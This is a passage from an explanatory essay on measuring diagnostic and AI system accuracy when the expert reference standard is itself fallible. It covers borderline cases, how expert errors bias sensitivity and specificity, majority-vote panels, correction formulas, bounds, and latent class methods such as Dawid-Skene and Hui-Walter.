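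Under the old labels, more extraverted students were significantly less accurate. Under the panel's grades, with indeterminate images excluded, the association reversed direction and wasn't significant. Baltay and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusion about extraversion and accuracy.

The new standard isn't necessarily better than the old one. Before their discussion, the panel's three members had a kappa of only 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the presence or absence of osteoarthritis. The kappa for presence or absence was 0.52 on the 27 images they later found determinate, but that leaves out the images they found hardest. The panel didn't follow a fixed rule to reach consensus, and images with identical initial grades sometimes received different final ones. The panel also gave higher grades on average than the collection (1.43 against 1.22), so its members may have applied a stricter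 standard for a healthy knee. Baltay and colleagues acknowledge all this and claim only that their conclusions changed depending on which of the two expert standards they used.

### Three accounts of vagueness and three ways of scoring

An evaluator can assign indeterminate cases to one side, exclude them, or give partial credit. These policies resemble three philosophical accounts of vagueness: the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists all three among the most popular accounts.

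All three try to solve an ancient puzzle. A one-day-old human is a child. If someone is a child one day, they are still a child the next. It seems to follow that a hundred-year-old is a child.

According to the epistemic theory, childhood ends on an exact day, though nobody can know which, so the second premise is false. Many philosophers find it incredible that people's loose use of the word "child" could pick out a particular day. Defenders reply that a word's meaning doesn't depend only on its speakers' deliberate decisions.

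If the theory is true, each indeterminate knee has a correct label, so assigning one is less strange, but nobody knows which label is correct. Counting all 23 knees as negative would be correct only if the unknown boundary lay above all of them. The main objection to assigning cases to a side is that the score then partly measures whether the system shares the evaluator's convention. A different convention may reverse the result, as it did for over-reliance. The policy is easier to defend when following the convention is part of the system's task. For example, if a clinic treats doubtful knees as healthy, a program for that clinic should do the same.

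According to supervaluationism, a vague word can be made precise in many admissible ways. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Each precise version of "child" has a last day of childhood, so the second premise is false on every version. An awkward consequence is that "there is a last day of childhood" is true, although no statement that a particular day is the last one is true.

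This corresponds roughly to excluding indeterminate cases, since the remaining ones have the same label wherever one draws the line. But the excluded cases may be common and important, and here they made up 46% of the images. The exclusion left 21 positive images and six negative ones, so a program that found osteoarthritis in every knee would have scored 77.8%, almost as high as the unaided students. Patients with doubtful knees will still visit the clinic, and the score doesn't show how the program would classify their images. An evaluator could also improve a system's score by declaring the cases it got wrong to be borderline.

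A supervaluationist could instead keep all the cases and accept only conclusions that hold on every admissible line. Baltay and colleagues tested the two extremes, but a line between them can give a score outside the range of those two. Suppose ten borderline images are ranked by severity and a program calls the worst five positive. It gets five right if all ten count as negative and five right if all ten count as positive, but it gets all ten right if the line falls in the middle.

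According to the degree theory, statements can be partly true, with truth values between 0 and 1. Each step from one day to the next is almost completely true, but the small losses of truth add up. Critics object that this replaces one artificially sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between 0.66 true and 0.67 true. Under the usual rules, if "Bozo is bald" is half true, the contradiction "Bozo is bald and Bozo is not bald" is also half true.

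The corresponding policy is partial credit. If either answer on an indeterminate knee earned half a mark, the students would have scored about 65.3% without help and 66.6% with it. Everyone gets the same marks on the 23 indeterminate images, so including them only dilutes the difference on the other 27. An evaluator could instead give each answer a mark equal to the share of experts who chose it. But that share may reflect the experts' slips, ignorance or forced choices as well as the vagueness of the case. And if the experts split two to one on a cell, the best possible score on it is two thirds, so no system can get full marks.

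An evaluator can give partial credit without accepting that truth comes in degrees. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a model in which the height that counts as "tall" varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 185 cm has an 84% probability of exceeding this threshold. This is how likely people are to call him tall, not how true it is that he is tall. Someone who believes that vague categories have exact but unknown boundaries could also give credit according to the probability that an answer is on the right side. The evaluator can therefore choose a policy that suits the score's purpose without first deciding which account of vagueness is correct.

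None of the three policies suits a question with several acceptable answers. If two treatments are equally good, a system should get full marks for either. Excluding the case would lose a useful test of whether the system avoids bad treatments.

It is often better to let both the experts and the system answer "borderline" in borderline cases. A program that gives this answer when a case is unclear can then score better than one that guesses. But experts have to decide where "borderline" begins, and that boundary is usually vague too. The osteoarthritis scale already has a grade for doubtful knees. When the panel's three members graded the X-rays independently, they were within one grade of each other 84% of the time, but they often disagreed about the exact grade.

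## How experts' errors distort a system's measured accuracy

Suppose every case is either positive or negative, and the experts are sometimes wrong. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, an evaluator who knows the experts' error rate can calculate how far the system's score will be from its real accuracy.

### A thousand patients

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease, so the prevalence is 10%. The experts have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, so they recognise 90 of the 100 sick patients and wrongly call 90 of the 900 healthy patients sick. The system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. Its errors are independent of the experts' errors, so it recognises 95% of the sick patients and clears 95% of the healthy ones, whether or not the experts classified them correctly.

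On average, the system flags 85.5 of the 90 sick patients whom the experts recognised and 4.5 of the 90 healthy patients whom they called sick. That makes 90 patients whom both the system and the experts call sick. The other entries in the table follow in the same way.

| | Experts: sick | Experts: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: sick | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| System: healthy | 90 | 770 | 860 |
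| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Scored against the experts, the system has an apparent sensitivity of 90/180 (50%) and an apparent specificity of 770/820 (93.9%). It agrees with the experts on 860 patients (86%). Anyone who assumed the experts were right would conclude that the system misses half of all sick patients, but it actually misses one in twenty.

The system and the experts disagree about 140 patients, and the system is right about 95 of them. When the experts' answers are used as the standard, all 140 disagreements count as the system's errors. The system actually makes 50 errors, 45 in these disagreements and five where the experts make the same mistake. Those five count as correct because the system's answers match the experts'.

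The apparent sensitivity is so low because half of the patients whom the experts call sick are healthy. The system correctly clears most of these, and each time it loses a mark. In general, let PPV be the share of the experts' positive labels that are correct, and NPV the share of their negative labels that are correct. If the errors are independent, then

apparent sensitivity = PPV × sensitivity + (1 − PPV) × (1 − specificity)

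apparent specificity = NPV × specificity + (1 − NPV) × (1 − sensitivity).

The sensitivity and specificity on the right are the system's real ones. PPV and NPV depend on the prevalence, p, and on the experts' own sensitivity and specificity, Se_E and Sp_E:

PPV = p × Se_E / [p × Se_E + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_E)]

NPV = (1 − p) × Sp_E / [(1 − p) × Sp_E + p × (1 − Se_E)].

In the example, PPV is 90/180 = 0.5, so the apparent sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. When PPV is 0.5, any system whose sensitivity equals its specificity has an apparent sensitivity of 50%, whether it is perfect or a coin toss. A developer who looked only at apparent sensitivity could not distinguish those two systems, although their apparent specificities would differ (98.8% and 50%).

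### Prevalence and the kind of error

The same system and the same experts produce very different scores in other groups of patients:

| Prevalence | Experts' positive labels that are correct | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 94.9% | 86% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 93.9% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 93.9% | 50% | 86% |

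Researchers often prefer sensitivity and specificity to other measures because they don't depend on prevalence. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that this advantage can disappear when the reference standard is imperfect. Two hospitals with the same program and equally good doctors may report sensitivities of 50% and 86% because prevalence differs between their patients.

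The distortion also depends on which mistakes the experts make. If they never call a healthy patient sick, their PPV is 1 and the system's apparent sensitivity is correct; only the apparent specificity is too low. Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*. An established test finds 80 of 100 sick patients and a new one finds 95, and neither raises a false alarm among 100 healthy people. Judged by the established test, the new one has the right sensitivity (76/80, or 95%), but its specificity appears to be 84% (101/120) instead of 100%, because 19 sick patients whom the established test missed are counted as false alarms.

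Errors in the reference method apparently also made a blood test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, look less accurate than it was. When judged against laboratory cultures of the bacteria, the blood test had a specificity of only 73.1%, and researchers discarded it. Lim and colleagues later used a statistical model that allowed for errors in the cultures. They estimated that culture detects only about 62% of cases and that the blood test's specificity is about 95%.

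They also reanalysed readings by three radiologists who had looked for thickening of the lung lining in 1,692 asbestos workers. With radiologist A as the reference standard, B and C have sensitivities of 52.3% and 60.2%. The model's estimates are higher, at 63.1% for B and 73.5% for C, because it estimates A's own sensitivity at only 75.1%. Such models estimate everyone's accuracy at once and need their own assumptions, but the increase is in the direction the algebra predicts. With independent errors, the apparent sensitivity is an average of the system's real sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, so a system that is better than chance can't appear more sensitive than it is.

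### When the system and the experts make the same mistakes

Suppose a second system copies the experts' answers for all 1,000 patients. Its apparent sensitivity, apparent specificity and agreement are all 100%, but it is right about only 90% of the patients. The first system is right about 95% of them but agrees with the experts on only 86%, so an evaluator who compares the two by agreement would choose the worse one.

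A network that learns from experts' labels may partly be such a copy. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what this could mean for programs that look for inflammation at the tips of teeth, when dentists' readings of the same X-rays provide both the training labels and the reference standard. Suppose the dentists recognise 27% of the diseased sites, the figure for a single digital X-ray in the study of human cadavers. A program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% when judged against the dentists, and its answers depend on the disease only through what the dentists see. Its real sensitivity is then

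0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.26.

The second term covers diseased sites that the dentists miss and the program flags by accident. Alkhattab and Bokhary call this a scenario and warn against using it as a correction. A program that picked up faint traces the dentists overlook would do better than 26%, and one that learned to ignore those traces would do slightly worse.

A program and a dentist who look at the same X-ray may miss the same lesions because some lesions don't show up on it. In a simulation based on a cadaver's jaw, lesions inside the spongy part of the bone were invisible on X-rays if they were smaller than 1 mm at the incisors or 3 mm at the molars. Keeping the program's answers from the dentists doesn't prevent these shared errors. To detect them, the reference standard has to draw on information that the program didn't have, such as a three-dimensional scan.

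Independent errors make a system look worse than it is, and copying the experts' errors makes it look better. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) show in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* that a tendency to share errors can bias the scores in either direction, although some researchers have thought that it always inflates them. In the paper's example, the test and the reference standard both have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8, and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. The test's sensitivity then looks too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, while the reverse is true of its specificity.

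To see why, suppose that "moderate" means a correlation of 0.5. Out of every 100 sick patients, the experts and the system each miss 20. If their errors were independent, they would both miss four of these patients, but with this correlation they both miss 12. They also share 12 false alarms out of every 100 healthy patients.

| Prevalence | Apparent sensitivity, independent errors | Apparent sensitivity, correlated errors | Apparent specificity, independent errors | Apparent specificity, correlated errors |
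|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 69% | 78% | 89% |
| 50% | 68% | 84% | 68% | 84% |
| 90% | 78% | 89% | 38% | 69% |

With correlated errors, the system flags 72 of the 80 sick patients whom the experts recognise, or 90%. It also flags 12 of the 20 healthy patients whom they call sick, or 60%. The apparent sensitivity is a weighted average of these two percentages. When the disease is rare, most of the experts' positive labels are false alarms, so the apparent sensitivity is close to 60%. When it is common, most of the labels are correct and the figure is close to 90%. The apparent sensitivity is below the real sensitivity of 80% when fewer than a third of patients are sick, and above it when more than a third are.

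Correlated errors raise every score in the table compared with independent errors. They also raise agreement from 68% to 84%, which is above the system's real accuracy of 80%. But at a prevalence of 10%, the increase isn't enough to make up for the experts' many false alarms.

If the reference standard never raises false alarms, shared errors can only inflate the apparent sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a constructed example in which the reference test detects half of all typhoid cases and has a specificity of 100%, while a new test detects 80%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's apparent sensitivity is correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4 among sick patients, it rises to 96%. Out of 100 sick patients, the new test misses 20, but the reference test also misses 18 of those, so only two are counted as errors.

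Choosing a different measure doesn't solve the problem. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four cells of the table into one number between −1 and 1, and its supporters argue that only a system that does well on both positive and negative cases can score highly. But Foody shows that a classifier no more skilled than a coin toss can score fairly high. The classifier must share errors with the experts, because if its errors were independent of theirs, it would agree with them no more often than chance and score 0.

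Evaluators seldom know which of these situations they are in, because counting the errors that a system shares with the experts requires knowing which of the experts' answers are wrong.

### Scores against a majority of experts

Many evaluations use the majority answer of several experts as the reference standard, then compare the system's score with that of an expert outside the panel. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, offer a simple model of how well such an outsider can be expected to do. It has three assumptions:

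1. The reference standard for each case is the majority answer.
2. An outside expert gives that answer with probability p_d, the share of similarly trained experts who give it. If three of five panel members chose the majority answer, p_d is about 0.6.
3. The answers to different cases are independent of each other.

The outsider's expected accuracy is then the average of p_d over all cases. If the panel splits three to two on each of 100 cases, the outsider should match about 60, and the probability of matching 80 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. If p_d is 0.9 instead, that probability is 99%. The outsider can be equally skilled in both situations, so a low score against a divided panel isn't evidence of a bad expert.

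The model depends only on what experts say, not on which answer is correct. It can also overestimate p_d when panels are small. If five readers decide by tossing coins, one answer will always get at least three votes, and on average the majority will have 69% of the votes. An evaluator who took this as p_d would expect a sixth coin-tosser to match the majority 69% of the time, when the real figure is 50%. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the observed share gets closer to the real p_d as the number of readers increases.

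The model was tested on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently judged whether each image showed each of several findings, such as an enlarged heart, and their majority answers formed the reference standard. Three other radiologists had read the same images. Their average accuracy was 0.95 where all five reference readers agreed and 0.63 where the five split three to two, close to the predicted 0.6.

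This is the best evidence for the model because the three radiologists had no part in the reference standard. Elangovan and colleagues had no outside experts for a set of mammograms and three sets of language questions, so they simulated them by picking at random from the reference readers' own answers. Experts simulated this way were bound to fit the prediction.

The researchers also gave the X-rays to several general-purpose AI models, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which are no longer the companies' newest. The clearest differences were for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

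| Reference readers' votes | Images | Outside radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The radiologists led both models by 26 percentage points on the unanimous images, but by only five and seven points on the split images. An evaluator whose test set contained mostly split images might conclude that the models were almost as good as radiologists at spotting a tube.

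The radiologists scored 90% on the images with one dissenter, well above the 80% that the model predicts. A tube is either there or not, so the dissenter had probably just overlooked it, and an outsider was unlikely to overlook the same one.

The earlier algebra explains why gaps shrink. Suppose the majority answer is correct with probability q, and two readers have real accuracies A and B, with errors independent of the panel's. The difference between their scores is

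(2q − 1) × (A − B).

If the majority is always right, the whole difference appears in the scores. If it is right on 60% of the split cases (q = 0.6), 2q − 1 is 0.2, so a real difference of 20 points is measured as four. If q is 0.5, the measured difference is zero, and if the majority is usually wrong, the worse reader gets the higher score.

The pattern did not hold for every finding. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the radiologists scored seven points higher than Gemini 3 on the split images and three points higher on the unanimous ones. Some of the striking contrasts also depend on very few images. For an enlarged heart, the F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct) was 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for Gemini 3 across all images. On the 162 unanimous images, only about six of which were positive, the scores were 0.70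 and 0.35.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever even experts don't score highly. This is useful and requires no extra labelling once several experts have labelled each case. But a high score on the unanimous cases is evidence only that the system can handle cases that experts find clear.

#### A system that predicts the majority

If the reference standard is the panel's majority answer, a system that always gives that answer scores 100%, higher than any expert who ever disagrees with the majority. On the X-rays, the outside radiologists matched the reference standard for lung opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, 86% of the time. A program that always predicted the majority answer would have scored 14 percentage points higher.

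A system can agree with a panel's majority more often than an individual expert does, even if it has never seen the panel's votes. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would read a certain kind of shadow as fluid and 40% would read it as scar tissue. A system that has learned from many radiologists' labels always answers "fluid". If an evaluator recruits five radiologists at random and treats their majority vote as correct, "fluid" will win 68% of the time, so the system scores 68%. A sixth radiologist, who says "fluid" 60% of the time, matches the majority only 54% of the time.

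If the shadow is scar tissue, the system is wrong every time, while the average radiologist is right 40% of the time. The system's lead in measured accuracy would be the same if the shadow were fluid. It leads because it always gives the more popular answer, which requires no knowledge of the disease beyond what radiologists already have.

The popular answer is often correct, though. If five experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 94% of the time. A system that reproduces the majority's answers would be much more reliable than any one expert, because it would avoid their individual slips. Hospitals might reasonably want such a system. But you can't tell from its score whether it repeats a mistake that most of the experts make, such as the one about the shadow.

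### Correcting for known errors

If evaluators know the experts' sensitivity and specificity, and the errors are independent, they can reverse the calculation. Staquet and colleagues published a way to do this in 1981. Using the table for the 1,000 patients, it works as follows:

1. Find the number of sick patients, D. The experts recognise 90% of the sick and wrongly flag 10% of the healthy, so 0.9D + 0.1(1,000 − D) = 180, which gives D = 100.
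2. Find how many of the 140 patients flagged by the system are sick, T. The experts called 50 of the 140 healthy. They would call 10% of the sick ones and 90% of the healthy ones healthy, so 0.1T + 0.9(140 − T) = 50, which gives T = 95.
3. The corrected sensitivity is T/D = 95/100, or 95%.

In general,

corrected sensitivity = (g × Sp_E − b) / [e − N(1 − Sp_E)]

corrected specificity = (h × Se_E − c) / (N × Se_E − e).

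Here N is the number of cases. The experts call e of them positive, and the system calls g positive and h negative. The number that only the system calls positive is b, and the number that only the experts call positive is c. For the 1,000 patients, the second formula gives (860 × 0.9 − 90)/(900 − 180) = 684/720, which is again 95%.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared the Staquet correction with the Brenner correction on simulated patients whose true condition they knew. When errors were independent and prevalence was 30%, the Staquet correction recovered the new test's real accuracy, whether the new test was better or worse than the reference standard. The Brenner correction did worse than no correction.

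The formula seems to be the reason. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues write Brenner's corrected sensitivity as the expression for apparent sensitivity, with the apparent values in place of the real ones. The correction therefore applies the distortion a second time, and would lower the sensitivity for the 1,000 patients from 50% to 35%.

The Staquet correction sometimes produced impossible results, such as sensitivities above 100%, when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the simulated patients were sick. Both corrections failed when the errors were dependent, although Staquet's still did better if the dependence was close to zero.

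In the example, a slight dependence between the system's errors and the experts' is enough to distort the corrected sensitivity. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about five patients, and the corrected sensitivity is 95%. If both were wrong about eight, with their individual accuracies unchanged, it would be 98.75%, and with ten it would be 101.25%. For the system that copies the experts, it would be 202.5%. An evaluator would know that a sensitivity above 100% is wrong, but 98.75% looks plausible.

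Small mistakes in estimating the experts' accuracy distort the results even more. Suppose the experts' specificity is 90%, but the evaluator believes it is 92%. The corrected sensitivity then falls from 95% to 79%. If the evaluator believes it is 88%, the corrected sensitivity rises to 122%.

Such figures usually come from studies of other experts and other patients. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues applied the corrections to published data on a laser device for detecting early decay in children's teeth. The reference standard was an examiner's visual inspection, for which earlier studies suggested a sensitivity of 79.6% and a specificity of 79.9%. With those error rates, an examiner would be expected to call only 79.6% of teeth decayed even if all of them were. This examiner called about 92% decayed, so the borrowed figures almost certainly didn't fit. Using them, the correction estimated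 that 120% of the teeth had decay and reduced the device's estimated specificity from 81% to 4%.

In another dataset, the correction gave a plausible result that could change what doctors do. The test looked for precancerous cells in anal smears from patients with HIV, and the reference standard was a biopsy with an assumed sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 91%. The smear test's sensitivity was 65% uncorrected, 89% with the Staquet correction and 50% with the Brenner correction. A doctor might rely on a negative result if the sensitivity were 89%, but hardly if it were 50%. Whether 89% is right depends on the two assumed figures and on whether the smear and the biopsy miss the same patients.

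Evaluators can show their uncertainty about the experts' accuracy by trying many values for it. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a validation of a program that looks for strokes on CT scans, drew 50,000 pairs of values for the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity, centred on 92% and 98%. It applied the correction with each pair, discarded pairs that implied a negative number of patients, and reported the share that remained, since a low share would suggest that the assumed values don't fit the data. This is better than relying on one pair, but every correction still assumes that the program's errors are independent of the radiologists', which is doubtful when both look at the same scans.

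### Bounds instead of a single figure

A more cautious approach is to calculate every value of the system's accuracy that the data allow, without assuming anything about shared errors. For overall accuracy, this is easy. Where the experts are right, agreeing with them and being right are the same thing. The two can differ only where the experts are wrong, so

agreement − experts' error rate ≤ accuracy ≤ agreement + experts' error rate.

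The system agrees with the experts on 86% of the 1,000 patients, and the experts are wrong about 10%, so the system's accuracy is between 76% and 96%. The copying system agrees with the experts 100% of the time, but its real accuracy is 90%, the lowest the rule allows.

Sensitivity can be much less certain. The experts called 180 patients sick, of whom 90 really were, and the system flagged 90 of the 180. The flagged patients could be exactly the 90 sick ones or exactly the 90 healthy ones. Counting the ten sick patients the experts missed, the system's sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 100%, while its specificity must be between 84.4% and 95.6%. The correction's precise sensitivity of 95% depended entirely on the assumption that the errors were independent.

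*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere et al., 2019), a review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect standard, found seven corrections for a reference standard of known accuracy. Only one of them, by Emerson and colleagues, gives an upper and a lower bound instead of a single value. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) proves which bounds are the narrowest possible and shows that sensitivity and specificity can't vary independently within them. Among the 1,000 patients, for example, a sensitivity of 0 is possible only with a specificity of 84.4%, and a sensitivity of 100% only with a specificity of 95.6%.

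The bounds are narrower when the condition is common. In one of Obradović's examples, half of the patients are sick, the reference test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the new test appears to have the same. The new test's real sensitivity and specificity are then between 80% and 100%. The new test may therefore be better than the reference test, a possibility that evaluators rule out when they treat the reference test as perfect.

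Evaluators can narrow the bounds further if they know something about the errors. Obradović says that a new test has a "tendency to wrongly agree" if, when the reference test is wrong about a patient, the new test is at least as likely to make the same mistake as to be right. If this holds for both sick and healthy patients, the upper bound in his example falls from 100% to 90%.

Under the same assumption, the system would have to flag at least 45 of the 90 healthy patients in the 1,000-patient example whom the experts called sick, so at most 45 of its flags among the patients they called sick would be correct. It could also recognise at most five of the ten sick patients whom the experts missed. Its sensitivity would therefore be at most 50%, whereas an evaluator who assumes independent errors would get 95% from the same table. For a network that learned from similar experts' labels, a tendency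 to repeat the experts' errors seems at least as plausible as independence.

Obradović applied the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. Its manufacturer had compared it with PCR, a laboratory test that almost never gives a false positive but misses some infections, often because the swab picked up no virus. A rapid test on a swab from the same place will probably miss those infections too. In the manufacturer's final data, the rapid test detected 84.6% of the infections that PCR detected. Obradović assumed that PCR detects 90% of infections and that the two tests tend to miss the same people, and estimated that the rapid test detected between 76.1% and 80% of all infections. The FDA had initially required an estimated sensitivity (the share of infections detected) of at least 80%. The manufacturer's figure exceeds that threshold, but Obradović's range reaches it only at its upper end.

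The range was narrow because PCR rarely gives false positives and researchers had a reasonable estimate of how many infections it misses. Panels of experts often raise false alarms, and their accuracy is usually much less certain. An evaluator using Obradović's method can allow for this by entering a range of values for the reference standard's accuracy and combining the resulting bounds, though the combined bounds will be wider. Obradović responds to the objection that nobody can know these values by arguing that evaluators who make no correction are also assuming a value, namely 100%.

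## Estimating the correct answers from several fallible raters

The corrections for experts' errors work only if the evaluator already knows how often the experts are wrong. When three or more raters judge the same cases, an evaluator can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree, without knowing any correct answers. The main condition is that the raters make mistakes independently.

### Three raters and no answer key

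Suppose three raters answer the same yes-or-no questions. Rater 1 is right with probability a1, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and raters 2 and 3 are right with probabilities a2 and a3. Raters 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens at a rate of

a1 × a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2).

Let c12 be twice this agreement rate minus one. Multiplying out gives

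c12 = (2a1 − 1)(2a2 − 1).

The quantity 2a − 1 is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The other two pairs provide c13 and c23, so there are three equations for three unknowns. In c12 × c13 / c23, the terms for raters 2 and 3 cancel out, which leaves

(2a1 − 1)² = c12 × c13 / c23.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c12 = 0.48, c13 = 0.32 and c23 = 0.24, so (2a1 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2a1 − 1 = 0.8, which means rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

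The square root could also be −0.8. Raters who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree just as often, because reversing everybody's answers doesn't change who agrees with whom. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the raters are right more often than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies a related method to AI judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. If the majority is usually wrong, this selects the solution with every answer reversed.

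### Why two raters are not enough

Most raters have a different sensitivity and specificity, so each adds two unknowns, and the prevalence is one more. The data consist of how often each pattern of answers occurs. R raters can produce 2^R patterns, and since the frequencies add up to 100%, 2^R − 1 of them are free to vary. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the two numbers:

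| Raters | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

With two raters, different explanations can fit the same data perfectly. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system and the experts both called 90 patients sick and 770 healthy, while 50 were sick only according to the system and 90 only according to the experts. At least three explanations produce exactly these counts, all with independent errors:

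| | Prevalence | Experts' sensitivity and specificity | System's sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both make mistakes | 10% | 90%, 90% | 95%, 95% |
| The experts are always right | 18% | 100%, 100% | 50%, 93.9% |
| The system is always right | 14% | 64.3%, 89.5% | 100%, 100% |

Testing a million patients would not help to choose between them. The unknowns are not "identifiable", meaning that more than one set of values could have produced the observed frequencies. A third rater can make the unknowns identifiable, apart from the mirror-image solution.

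### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Latent class models treat the correct answer as a hidden category. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to fit one to questions with any number of possible answers. Its data included five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery.

If evaluators knew the correct answers, they could count each rater's errors, and if they knew the error rates, they could work out which answers were probably correct. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

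1. Give each case a provisional answer, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these answers as correct, and calculate the prevalence of each answer and how often each rater gives each response when it is the correct one.
3. For each case and each possible answer, multiply the answer's prevalence by the probability that every rater would have responded as they did if it were correct. Scale the results so that they add up to 1.
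4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. A case that is 90% likely to be positive now counts as nine tenths of a positive case.

After each round, the observed data are at least as probable under the new estimates as under the old ones. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby without being the best overall. Careful users therefore run it from many starting points.

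For example, Lim and colleagues reanalysed three radiologists' readings of X-rays from 1,692 male asbestos workers. At least two of the radiologists reported thickening of the lung lining in 76 of the men, so the first estimate of prevalence is 4.5%. Radiologist 1 reported thickening in 65 of these 76 men and in 23 of the other 1,616, which gives an initial sensitivity of 85.5% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. The other two radiologists have initial sensitivities of 75% and 84.2%, and false-alarm rates of 3.7% and 1.3%.

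In some men, only radiologist 1 saw thickening. If such a man has it, the other two missed it, and the product in step 3 is 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.25 × 0.158 = 0.0015. If he doesn't have it, the product is 0.955 × 0.0142 × 0.963 × 0.987 = 0.0129. The probability that he has thickening is therefore 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.0129), or about 10%. The last column of the next table uses the final estimates that Walter and Irwig report.

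| Who reported thickening | Men | Majority vote | Probability after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Only radiologist 1 | 23 | 0 | 10% | 27% |
| Only radiologist 2 | 59 | 0 | 2% | 6% |
| Only radiologist 3 | 21 | 0 | 10% | 27% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | 1 | 98% | 99% |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | 1 | 90% | 95% |
| All three | 34 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

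The final estimates of the radiologists' sensitivities are 76.5%, 64.4% and 74.9%. Each is about ten percentage points lower than the initial estimate from the majority vote, which was too high partly because the radiologist's own vote counted towards the majority. The standard errors are large, at 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men had thickening. Walter and Irwig add that radiologist 2 may look worse only because radiologists 1 and 3 make some of the same errors.

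The algorithm can also reject the answer most raters chose. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. But the first two wrongly put 40% and 30% of category 2 items into category 1, while the third rarely misses a category 1 item, so the probability that the item belongs to category 1 is only 11%.

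A rater who gives the same mix of answers regardless of the case has no effect on the result, however confident they are. In this respect, the algorithm improves on the 1997 competence score. A consistently biased rater can still be useful because the algorithm allows for the bias.

Passonneau and Carpenter used the algorithm to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 online workers per word. Most of the resulting labels had a high estimated probability of being correct, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. But these probabilities come from the model, so they will be too high if the workers tend to misread the same sentences.

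### Two tests in two populations

An evaluator with only two raters can sometimes make up for the missing third by testing two groups of people. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups but that the disease is more common in one group than in the other. The six unknowns are then two error rates for each test and one prevalence for each group. Each group provides three free frequencies, so there are as many frequencies as unknowns.

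Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium.

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Few people in the school district have tuberculosis, so nearly everyone with a negative Mantoux test there is healthy. The Tine test was positive for 9 of these 537 people, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%. In the sanatorium, most people with a positive Mantoux test are sick. The Tine test was negative for 31 of these 918 people, which suggests a miss rate of about 3.4%. Solving all six equations also allows for the Mantoux test's errors, and gives rates of 1.6% and 3.1%. The full solution still works when the two prevalences are less extreme, but if they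 are equal, the second group adds no new equations.

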